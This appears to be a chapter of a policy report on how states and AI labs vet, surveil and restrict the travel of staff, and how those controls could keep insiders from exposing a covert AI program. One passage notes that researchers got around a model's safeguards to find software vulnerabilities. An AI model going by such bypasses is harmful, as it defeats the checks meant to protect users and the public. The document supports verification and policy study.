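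A general clearance requirement would in effect be a citizenship requirement, since the US government grants clearances only to citizens and gives non-citizens limited access in rare cases. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue instead for risk-based vetting, which would let laboratories keep recruiting researchers worldwide. Companies already do some vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it runs strict personnel vetting and warns in its stock-market filing of job applicants with false identities. The filing also warns that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which no check before hiring would catch.

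American politicians have concentrated on Chinese nationals. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans urged the Energy Department to remove Chinese nationals from its laboratories to protect a national AI program, the Genesis Mission, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. About 3,200 received approval to work there in fiscal 2024, according to an *Epoch Times* figure relayed by LatestLY. In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine technology companies, asking how they vet staff and how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

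The worry about theft has some basis. In January 2026, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. In October, as Mint's *AI national security threat* describes, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint.

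Nationality is nevertheless a crude test. If, hypothetically, 10 of the 3,200 Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories were spies, expelling them all would remove 319 innocent people for every spy, compared with about 200 under the strict polygraph setting. It would also miss every spy who was an American citizen.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction lasted a few weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United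 States, including the company's own employees. The order did not cover older models.

The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. The order shut foreign engineers out of systems that some of them had helped to build, although no one had accused any employee of wrongdoing.

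The order drew on export law, whose deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account of the letter, says that Anthropic could give foreign nationals access only with a license and faced criminal and civil penalties if it refused. The ordinary deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, but the order as Anthropic described it covered "any foreign national".

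Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures and more joint research. None of its published commitments covered staff nationality or vetting.

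### The cost in talent

The order alarmed other companies that depend on foreign researchers. According to a report by The Information, relayed by The State of AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that leadership in AI requires hiring the best people from anywhere. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicting that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home.

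Earlier visa delays and espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed, did not drive many Chinese AI researchers out of American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had moved to Chinese ones. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

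The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the 10, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs in limited data that more talented researchers now stay in China from the start. Their figures end before the June order, so the figures cannot be used to test Marcus's prediction.

A broad citizenship rule would probably hurt the United States far more than an order that lasted less than three weeks. Of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019, 27% had taken their first degree in China and only 31% in the United States. Some of those educated abroad have since become citizens, so the rule would exclude a smaller share than were educated abroad, but still a large one.

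A covert program could avoid much of this problem by applying the strictest rules only to a small group, as Nevo suggests for the most advanced models. If 50 people can do the hidden work, a state can choose citizens who pass every check and let foreigners continue with the declared research. At the freight laboratory, those foreigners would be the planners who notice that half the chips are always busy.

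## Staff surveillance and insider-risk monitoring

An engineer can pass every background check and still decide two years later to tell outsiders about the program, so laboratories keep monitoring staff after hiring them.

### What employers watch

Insider-risk monitoring compares what employees do with what their jobs require and with what they usually do. Software collects most of the records, and analysts look into the cases that stand out.

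| Record | What might worry an analyst at the freight laboratory |
|---|---|
| Access logs | A freight planner opens the agent team's files |
| Data transfers | An engineer copies hundreds of files to a personal account |
| Unusual behavior | Someone starts working at night or prints far more than before |
| Physical entry | An employee keeps visiting a building where they have no work |
| Outside contacts | An employee exchanges messages with a journalist or a foreign official |

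Each of these can have an innocent explanation. The planner may have clicked on the wrong folder, and the night worker may have a new baby.

### How watching prevents reports

Monitoring deters people, even if the system is much less capable than they believe.

Monitoring can also identify people before they report. Someone who wants outsiders to believe them usually looks for documents, and the search leaves a trail that may last for weeks. The laboratory can then cut off the person's access, and a state can arrest them.

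Identifying who disclosed information comes too late to prevent the disclosure but may discourage others. In 2017, the NSA investigated the leak of a classified report on Russian election hacking. It found that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the news outlet that received it. In 2018, a court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

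As part of monitoring, employers disable USB ports, block personal email and ban phones from sensitive rooms. An engineer can still describe the program from memory, but has no files or photos to support the account.

A company mostly monitors its own computers and buildings. A state security service can also monitor home phones, bank records and relatives, and the Soviet Union put such a service inside the workplace.

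### The Soviet First Departments

Soviet factories and research institutes that did secret work each had a First Department, an office that enforced secrecy and in practice answered to the KGB. It kept the secret documents and recorded who borrowed them. It also controlled typewriters and copying machines, reviewed scientific papers before publication and had a say in who could travel abroad. Informers among the staff reported conversations to the KGB.

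The First Department covered nearly every channel an insider might use to leak secrets. A scientist who wanted to tell foreigners about a weapons program had to borrow the documents from this department, which also watched staff for disloyalty and could block conference trips.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, photographed secret documents for the CIA for about six years. According to the CIA's published history of the case, he signed them out of the institute's First Department and took them home at lunchtime. When the department began holding people's building passes while they had documents out, the CIA forged him a second pass. The KGB arrested him in 1985, probably because a former CIA officer had betrayed him. The department's records did not expose him, but he had the help of the CIA's forgers, which an engineer acting alone on grounds of conscience would not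 have had.

### The American insider-threat program

In 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of classified documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011. The order required every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created a National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to help agencies build these programs.

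The US government followed with minimum standards in November 2012. Each agency must put a senior official in charge and monitor what users do on classified networks. Its analysts combine those records with information from personnel, security and counterintelligence offices. Agencies also train cleared staff to report worrying behavior by colleagues. The American system therefore has human observers too, although they report openly to an official program. In 2016, the government extended similar duties to companies with classified contracts.

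The order prohibits insider-threat programs from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects, a limit that the Soviet First Departments did not have.

The American program has also missed people who took large amounts of classified material. In 2013, Edward Snowden copied NSA files at a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed the agency's newest anti-leak software, according to officials who spoke to Reuters. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. His superiors had already caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop, but they did not act firmly enough.

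### Security at AI companies in late 2026

The order does not cover ordinary commercial AI research, but the leading American companies have adopted many of the same measures. The *Financial Times* described some of them in a November 2026 article, which Constantin summarized for The Next Web. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so its claims are less certain than what the companies have confirmed.

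| Company | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and recruits from the CIA | *Financial Times* report |
| Anthropic | Recruits from US intelligence in "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff | *Financial Times* report |
| Anthropic | Access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Company statement |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | *Financial Times* report |
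| Meta | About 20 dismissals for leaking, announced in February 2025 | Company statement |

At Meta, even senior vice-presidents reportedly need approval to visit the building. A rule like that keeps out thieves, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice something wrong.

OpenAI trains its staff to be wary of outsiders. According to Mint, one training scenario features a spy who brings a child to a playground and makes small talk with an employee about work. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office, and Anthropic and Google employees have received similar warnings. Such training helps against spies, but it may also make employees less willing to speak to a journalist, or even to an inspector they have never met.

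OpenAI's security was much looser until recently, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been warning leaders and the board about it since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Most of the company's code was in one repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

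OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and has no model weights in the shared repository. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving security.

The open repository made theft easier, but it also made a secret project harder to hide from colleagues. If the freight laboratory stored all its code in an open repository, any planner could come across the agents. Moving the agent code to a restricted repository would mean fewer insiders knew about the agents, even if the laboratory did it only to stop spies.

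### Dismissals over leaks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later predicted a government takeover of AI work, was one of the employees who complained. According to Reuters, he wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Press reports said the company suspected him and a colleague of leaking. He has said that the supposed leak was a paper on safety ideas that he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that his memo to the board about security was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to it. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but whoever was right, other employees could conclude that a company can dismiss a recent critic of management under a rule against leaking.

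### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The television was in a room used for leadership meetings and briefings for government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the employee who planted the device. It fired him and called in the FBI.

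On October 9, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team. He is charged with using, or trying to use, an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

The prosecution's evidence comes from many kinds of record:

- The conference room had no camera in late September, but other office cameras showed Alfozan nearby.
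- Someone using his account had asked an internal tool where the company's leaders met.
- A chatbot account in his wife's name had received questions about building an audio recorder and encrypting its memory card.
- A camera installed after the discovery showed him, prosecutors say, looking behind the television on October 5.

Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

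Prosecutors also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that his lawyer, William Pernik, denied that Alfozan meant to flee and noted that he had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November 6. Pernik also told The National that a person's birthplace "is not evidence of anything" (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026).

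The espionage theory has since weakened. In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing the following week, they said his computer contained trade-secret material and one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse granted bail of $1 million and said there was "no spy story" at that point. The trial is due to begin on January 20, but the defense wants a delay.

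If the allegations are true, OpenAI had no way to detect the device being brought in but identified a suspect within days of finding it. OpenAI could learn much more from its records about who had been near the room than about why. Prosecutors wrote in October that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. Nothing made public suggests that he meant to expose wrongdoing, but an employee who recorded a meeting to prove a treaty violation would leave much the same evidence.

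### How often monitoring accuses the innocent

One common way to catch insiders is to plant decoys, such as a fake password file that nobody needs for their work. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often decoys would catch a malicious insider and how often they would flag an innocent one, assuming that a system flags anyone who touches decoys a set number of times within a set period.

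Suppose the system flags people after two contacts. With n decoys, an employee who opens each new decoy at an average rate of λ per week makes a first contact at the rate r<sub>1</sub> = nλ. One decoy is then familiar and n − 1 are still new. If the employee returns to the familiar one at the rate λ′, the second contact comes at the rate r<sub>2</sub> = (n − 1)λ + λ′. When the two rates differ, the chance that the system flags the employee within T weeks is

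1 − (r<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−r<sub>1</sub>T</sup> − r<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−r<sub>2</sub>T</sup>) / (r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)

With one decoy monitored for six weeks, a malicious insider who first opens it at a rate of 1 per week and returns to it at a rate of 2 per week has a 99.5% chance of being flagged. An innocent employee with rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per week has a 6.7% chance.

Mehrani and colleagues varied the rates of first contact and chose the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to suit each case. Every design in the table catches at least 99% of malicious insiders. The table's percentages are the share of innocent employees each design also flags.

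| New decoys opened by innocent staff (each decoy, per week) | Malicious insider opens 0.5 | Opens 1 | Opens 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.4% | 14.4% | 7.8% |

The false alarms are worst when a malicious insider is cautious and innocent staff are curious, because the two behave alike. These rates are assumed rather than measured in a workplace, so the table cannot show how well any real company's system performs.

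If the freight laboratory had one thief among its 500 employees, the best design in the table would flag about 16 innocent people along with the thief, and the worst would flag about 371. The 3.3% false-alarm rate applies to a single four-week period. If the laboratory ran 13 such periods a year and reset the counts each time, an innocent employee would have a 35% chance of at least one false alarm over the year.

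Waiting for more evidence often reduces false alarms. In the case where the two-contact rule flags 27.7% of innocent staff, a one-contact rule would flag at least 60%. But requiring a third contact can increase false alarms, because the laboratory may need more decoys to keep catching 99% of malicious insiders. In one case, the share of innocent staff flagged rises from 14.4% to 22.0%.

The best setting also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In one scenario with five employees, one of them malicious, Mehrani and colleagues treated a false accusation as ten times as harmful as a week of undetected damage. The best design under the two-contact rule then caught 82% of malicious insiders and flagged 3.3% of innocent ones. When they reversed the ratio, the best design caught nearly all malicious insiders but flagged 58% of innocent ones.

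A state hiding a treaty violation has reason to choose stricter staff monitoring, since one convincing report could expose the whole program. But it would then have to investigate many loyal people, and some might become resentful enough to talk.

Even the lenient setting could suppress many reports. Suppose everyone who prepares a report on the freight laboratory searches its files as the malicious insider does, and the laboratory catches and stops 82% of them. With no other controls, the chance of three years without a convincing report would rise from 22% to 76%. If only half of them searched the files and the others spoke from memory, the chance would rise to 41%. Reports without documents would probably be less convincing, which would raise the chance further.

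### Thieves and whistleblowers leave the same traces

The model assumes that every employee is either innocent or malicious. An engineer searching for proof that the laboratory is breaking an agreement fits neither category but would probably open decoys about as often as a malicious employee, so a system working exactly as designed could still catch a whistleblower.

From 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration monitored the computers of a group of its scientists, suspecting them of leaking manufacturers' confidential information. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. Monitoring software captured images of their screens, including messages to members of Congress and drafts of complaints to the federal office that protects whistleblowers. An inspector general later found that the agency's concern about leaks was reasonable, but that it should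 have considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate.

Executive Order 13587 bars insider-threat programs from seeking to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. A rule like this can restrict what officials look for and how they use what they find, but it can't easily stop monitoring software from recording a lawful complaint along with everything else on the screen. The employee also has to trust the officials, who may work for the people named in the complaint.

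The case for monitoring is nonetheless strong, because foreign governments do recruit technology workers. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia in a bribery scheme, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty Of Acting As An Agent*. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up the data of more than 6,000 users, including known critics of the Saudi government, over about six months in 2015. He told his superiors that he had been curious, Maine Public reported. He left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

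Better monitoring might have stopped Alzabarah earlier, but monitoring doesn't always work in time. Google's systems detected an engineer, Samaneh Ghandali, and the company revoked her access in August 2023, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*. Prosecutors allege that a personal device linked to her was used in Iran that December to open the company's confidential documents. No court had tested the charges when the article was published.

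If a laboratory stopped monitoring its staff, this would also create a problem for the agreement that whistleblowers are supposed to protect. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service could reveal a violation, but could also steal the AI agents and help another state build its own. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept an agreement that forbids them to monitor AI staff.

How much staff surveillance hinders a verifier depends on who is watching. If a company monitors only its own systems, a freight planner who has noticed that half the chips are always busy can still go home and call an inspector. That call would be far more dangerous under something like a First Department, with informers at work and a security service able to listen to the planner's phone.

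## Passports, travel approval and exit bans

An engineer who thinks a security service is listening to their phone may still hope to speak freely on a trip abroad. States can prevent such trips in many ways, from a manager's quiet advice not to travel to an order that stops the engineer at the airport.

### What an informant gains by leaving

In a foreign capital, the engineer from the freight laboratory can describe the secret AI agents without risking immediate arrest. Officials there can question the engineer for weeks, check the answers against satellite images and chip sales, and ask again about anything that does not match. The engineer can also hand over a notebook or memory card that would have been hard to send safely.

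Emigrants can support one another's accounts. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The Western public knew almost nothing about it until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, mentioned it in an article for *New Scientist*. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, then reported that he had driven through the contaminated area in 1960. Neither man had worked at the plant, so travel limits on its staff would not have applied to them.

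A potential informant whose relatives would stay behind has a strong reason to keep quiet. Under a 1934 Soviet law, if a soldier fled abroad, the authorities could exile the adult relatives who lived with him to Siberia for five years, even if they had known nothing about his plans. Elsewhere, informants may fear less formal reprisals, such as a spouse losing a job. An offer of asylum that covers only the informant does not remove this fear.

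### Seven kinds of exit control

The table runs roughly from the weakest control to the strongest. The last two rows extend a control to former staff and to families.

| Control | Who usually imposes it | Usual legal basis | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Employer or ministry | None | Trips by people who want to stay in favor |
| Duty to report a trip | Employer or government agency | Contract or security rules | Secret trips by people who plan to return |
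| Prior approval | Government agency, or an employer acting for it | Clearance rules or secrecy law | Trips to places or people that officials distrust |
| Custody of the passport | Employer | Often only an internal rule | Sudden departures through a normal border crossing |
| Formal exit ban | Police, courts or a security ministry | Statute | Any lawful departure, even after resigning |
| Restriction after leaving the job | The state | Secrecy law or a signed pledge | Resigning in order to travel |
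| Limits on relatives | Passport office or security service | Often unwritten | A family leaving together |

The first three rules let employees keep their passports, so an engineer who never intends to come back can still board a plane and lose only a job they were already giving up. The rules work much better against a whistleblower who wants to speak to an inspector at a conference and then return to work.

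If the employer holds the passport, the engineer has to ask for it and give a reason, or report it lost and risk the passport office contacting the employer. A formal exit ban also covers people who have resigned, because border officers enforce it.

The legal basis of a control affects whether an employee can challenge it. Someone under a formal ban may be able to find out which authority imposed it and appeal. If a manager has merely suggested not travelling, there is no formal decision to appeal, and the employee may never learn whether the suggestion came from the company or the state.

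### Travel approval for cleared Americans

The United States requires many people with security clearances to get approval before private trips abroad. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, took effect in June 2017 and covers people who have access to classified information or hold sensitive posts. Before a trip, they must submit an itinerary and, with some exceptions, wait for approval. They must also list their foreign traveling companions and any planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens. Afterward, they must report unplanned contacts and anything suspicious.

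An agency can refuse a trip if it considers the risk unacceptable and cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveler or of classified information. Agencies may also approve a list of countries in advance, according to ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*. ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026) explains that even a layover can require permission if the traveler plans to leave the airport's transit zone. An unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico requires only a report within five business days.

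Cleared employees at defense contractors have had to report foreign travel since August 2022. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees these contractors, and its *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the number of cleared employees above 1 million, spread over 12,000 facilities.

Breaking SEAD 3's rules brings administrative penalties, which can include losing the clearance. The directive does not take away passports or ban anyone from leaving the country, so it would barely hinder a defector, but it is a bigger obstacle to someone who wants to keep working. Cleared staff must also report close or continuing relationships with foreigners, and approaches by journalists seeking classified information, even if the staff disclosed nothing. An engineer who secretly met a foreign official would have to report the meeting or break the rules and risk being caught.

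Officials have good reason to ask about travel even when the traveler has broken no rules. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing for staff, warns that foreign intelligence services may approach travelers at conferences, follow them or question them at airports.

### American passport refusals in the 1950s

The US government once kept some citizens from going overseas by refusing them passports. Emergency rules from 1941 made it illegal to leave for most destinations without a passport, and Congress renewed the power in 1952.

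In January 1952, the chemist Linus Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in England about the structure of proteins. The society had called the meeting partly to settle a dispute over his discovery, the alpha helix, a coiled shape found in many proteins. Ruth Shipley of the State Department's Passport Division refused the application in February because the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Linus Pauling*, he recalled that officials also told him his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough.

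Delay could have the same effect as refusal. Pauling planned to attend a scientific congress in India that opened on January 2, 1954. On December 31, the department told him that it would take no action before January 4, so he withdrew his application.

The Supreme Court limited this power in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The State Department had denied passports to the artist Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl, who refused to swear whether they had ever been Communists. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that a passport's "crucial function today is control over exit". The Court ruled against the department because Congress had not authorized it to refuse passports over people's beliefs or associations, and so did not decide how far Congress could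 restrict travel.

Justice Tom Clark made the security case for exit control in his dissent. He pointed out that Congress had passed its 1918 travel law after officials complained that they could not stop suspected German agents from leaving. Senators had heard that news of American troop movements was reaching Germany through Mexico. In Clark's view, Congress had meant the State Department to refuse passports to people whose travel would endanger the country.

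In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organizations to apply for a passport. The law applied regardless of how much members knew about the organization, how active they were, where they were going and why. A member would commit a crime by applying for a passport to read rare manuscripts at Oxford, but could go to Canada without a passport, even to commit crimes against the United States.

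The Court gave the government more leeway when a former insider was revealing secrets. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA employee who was exposing the agency's officers from abroad. Courts should defer to the executive in national-security cases like this, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Haig v. Agee*.

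These cases suggest that an American ban on travel by all AI researchers would be hard to defend. A rule covering only people who know particular secrets would be easier to defend, especially if Congress had clearly authorized it. SEAD 3 avoids much of the problem because people accept its terms in exchange for access to secrets.

### Soviet exit visas and closed cities

Soviet citizens needed a government exit visa to leave the country. For decades no published legal code governed these visas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Refuseniks Pessimistic on New Emigration Law*. In 1986, Jews were receiving about 1,000 exit visas a year, while an estimated 200,000 or more wanted to leave. Applicants the government refused became known as refuseniks.

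Soviet officials often cited secrecy when they refused to let people emigrate. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Secrecy Grounds for Denying Emigration Comes Under Scrutiny*, about 239 Jewish scientists had reportedly waited years for permission, and the authorities often held back their families too. The Scientist's *Soviets Urged to Shorten Life of State Secrets* reports that the mathematician Irina Brailovsky could not leave because she "had been able during her work to listen and hear something secret". She and her husband reached Israel fifteen years later.

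Officials gave the dissident poet Viktor Nekipelov a series of reasons for not letting him leave, which an underground journal recorded in *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978*. They first wanted proof that the man who had invited him abroad was really his twin brother, and told him that his father opposed his leaving. In March 1978, they told him to wait because his son was in the army. The son finished his service in May. In July, a colonel refused the visa on security grounds, although Nekipelov protested that he had never had access to state secrets.

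Soviet scientists risked their careers just by applying to emigrate. Some lost their posts the same day, and refuseniks could also lose access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries, according to Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union*. An insider planning to defect therefore could not apply without alerting their employer.

The strictest controls restricted movement within the country. The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for nuclear weapons work, left them off public maps and put guards at the gates. In the early years, most residents of Ozersk, next to the plutonium plant, could not leave even to visit relatives. The state gave them better food and housing than most Soviet citizens had. Closed cities kept staff away from foreigners as well as from the border, which exit visas alone could not do.

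Some controls outlasted the Soviet Union. A 1991 law allowed citizens to travel but let the state impose an extendable five-year travel ban on people who had worked with important secrets. In 1995, a campaigner estimated that as many as 8,000 people could not travel abroad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Passport Denied*. Rudolf Masarsky, an engineer, had left a nuclear submarine plant and applied to emigrate. Four years later, the Russian security service extended the refusal to let him go, according to JTA's *Post-Communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave*.

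A quarantine can matter to a covert program even if few people leave each year. The freight laboratory loses 50 people a year who know its secret, so over three years it has an average of 75 such former employees, alongside 500 current ones. If free travel makes former staff five times as likely to produce a convincing report (0.5% a year instead of 0.1%), the chance of three years without one is only 7%. A quarantine that lowers their rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 18%.

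### Whether blocking exit silences people or provokes them

People who cannot leave might give up, or they might become angry enough to talk. The usual terms for this question come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguished two responses to a failing firm, organization or country. Exit means leaving it, and voice means complaining in the hope of changing it. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and can make them more willing to speak up. Because people who leave are no longer around to complain, easy exit can weaken voice. By the same reasoning, a state that blocks exit should face more complaints.

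East Germany did not fit this pattern for most of its history. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The country's largest early uprising came in June 1953, when people could still leave through Berlin, and nothing comparable happened again until 1989. Tietzel and Weber argue in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall* (1994) that the government could not have suppressed opposition effectively without the ban on exit, because critics could have escaped punishment by leaving.

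East Germany let some people emigrate, and officials could use this to get rid of critics while keeping useful professionals such as doctors and engineers. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, a study of more than 20,000 pages of East German emigration files, found that active opponents were more likely than others to receive permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Professionals were less likely to receive permission.

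In September 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left. Demonstrations in East Germany grew quickly, reaching about 70,000 people in Leipzig on October 9. Some marchers chanted that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying, and often the same people chanted both. Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, that exit and voice had worked together to bring down the regime. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, treats the mass departures as a focal point that set off protest among those who remained.

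An informant's situation is different because the people who need to hear the complaint are abroad, so leaving is part of speaking up. A covert program also cannot send its critics abroad, as East Germany did, because they would take the secret with them. It has to keep its angriest employees in the country and watch them. A verifier may also need only one engineer to come forward, far fewer than the thousands who must act together in a protest movement.

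We can estimate how much anger an exit ban would have to cause to cancel its benefit to the program. Suppose that, in the worked example, a ban lowers the chance that an attempt gets through from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance that the recipients believe it from 0.4 to 0.3. The chance of three silent years then rises from 22% to 57%. Insiders would have to become 2.7 times as willing to report to bring it back down to 22%. These figures are invented, but a ban would have to anger insiders a great deal before it increased the number of convincing reports.

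JTA reported that more than 100 refuseniks met in a Moscow apartment in the late 1980s to discuss the secrecy rules, with foreign reporters present. Many refuseniks had already lost their careers, so the state had fewer ways to threaten them. But they were campaigning for the right to leave, so their meeting is weak evidence about whether people who held real secrets would have revealed them.

Exit control probably silences insiders most effectively when the state can also punish them at home. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, people can fight a travel ban in public, as Rockwell Kent did, and attract more attention than the trip would have.

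### What exit control cannot stop

People barred from leaving a country can still send information out of it. Adolf Tolkachev, for example, passed his photographs to CIA officers in Moscow. An engineer without such help might still reach an outsider through an encrypted message or a traveling friend, though the report would be harder to believe.

Insiders can also talk to foreigners without leaving the country, because conference guests, business partners, journalists and diplomats visit. A state can keep visitors away from the laboratory, especially in a closed city, but many of the planners doing ordinary freight work need to meet foreign customers. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might also have a right to enter, and other governments would notice if the state refused them.

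Another weakness is that a state usually restricts people once it considers them important, which gives ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before then. A student may go abroad for a doctorate and stay, or a junior engineer may resign before a promotion that would mean giving up a passport. They will know less than senior staff but may know enough to tell outsiders which building to investigate.

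To prevent this, a state could restrict students and junior staff too. That would mean controlling far more people, most of whom know nothing secret, and would give researchers already abroad a reason not to return. It would also cut the state's scientists off from foreign colleagues. In 1952, Pauling was absent from a meeting in England where the experts on protein structure debated his discovery, so he could not answer them.

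## Travel limits on Chinese AI staff, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. By September 2026, some researchers and executives at private companies needed approval for any trip abroad, and so did some of their spouses and children. Nearly all of this comes from news reports based on anonymous sources. The main public document, a set of exit and entry rules that took effect in September 2026, describes a different kind of control.

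### Advice to avoid the United States

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early March 2025 that Chinese officials were telling AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the warnings came from officials in the technology centers of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province and were not a formal ban. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that the advice also covered travel to US allies and applied to executives in other sensitive industries. The advice made an exception for absolutely necessary trips.

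The *Journal* described three fears behind the advice: AI experts might reveal sensitive information, American companies might buy valuable Chinese technology, and US authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing. The fear of detention had a precedent in December 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecom company Huawei, at the request of the United States. President Trump then said he might intervene in her case if it would help secure a trade deal with China.

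### Passports at DeepSeek

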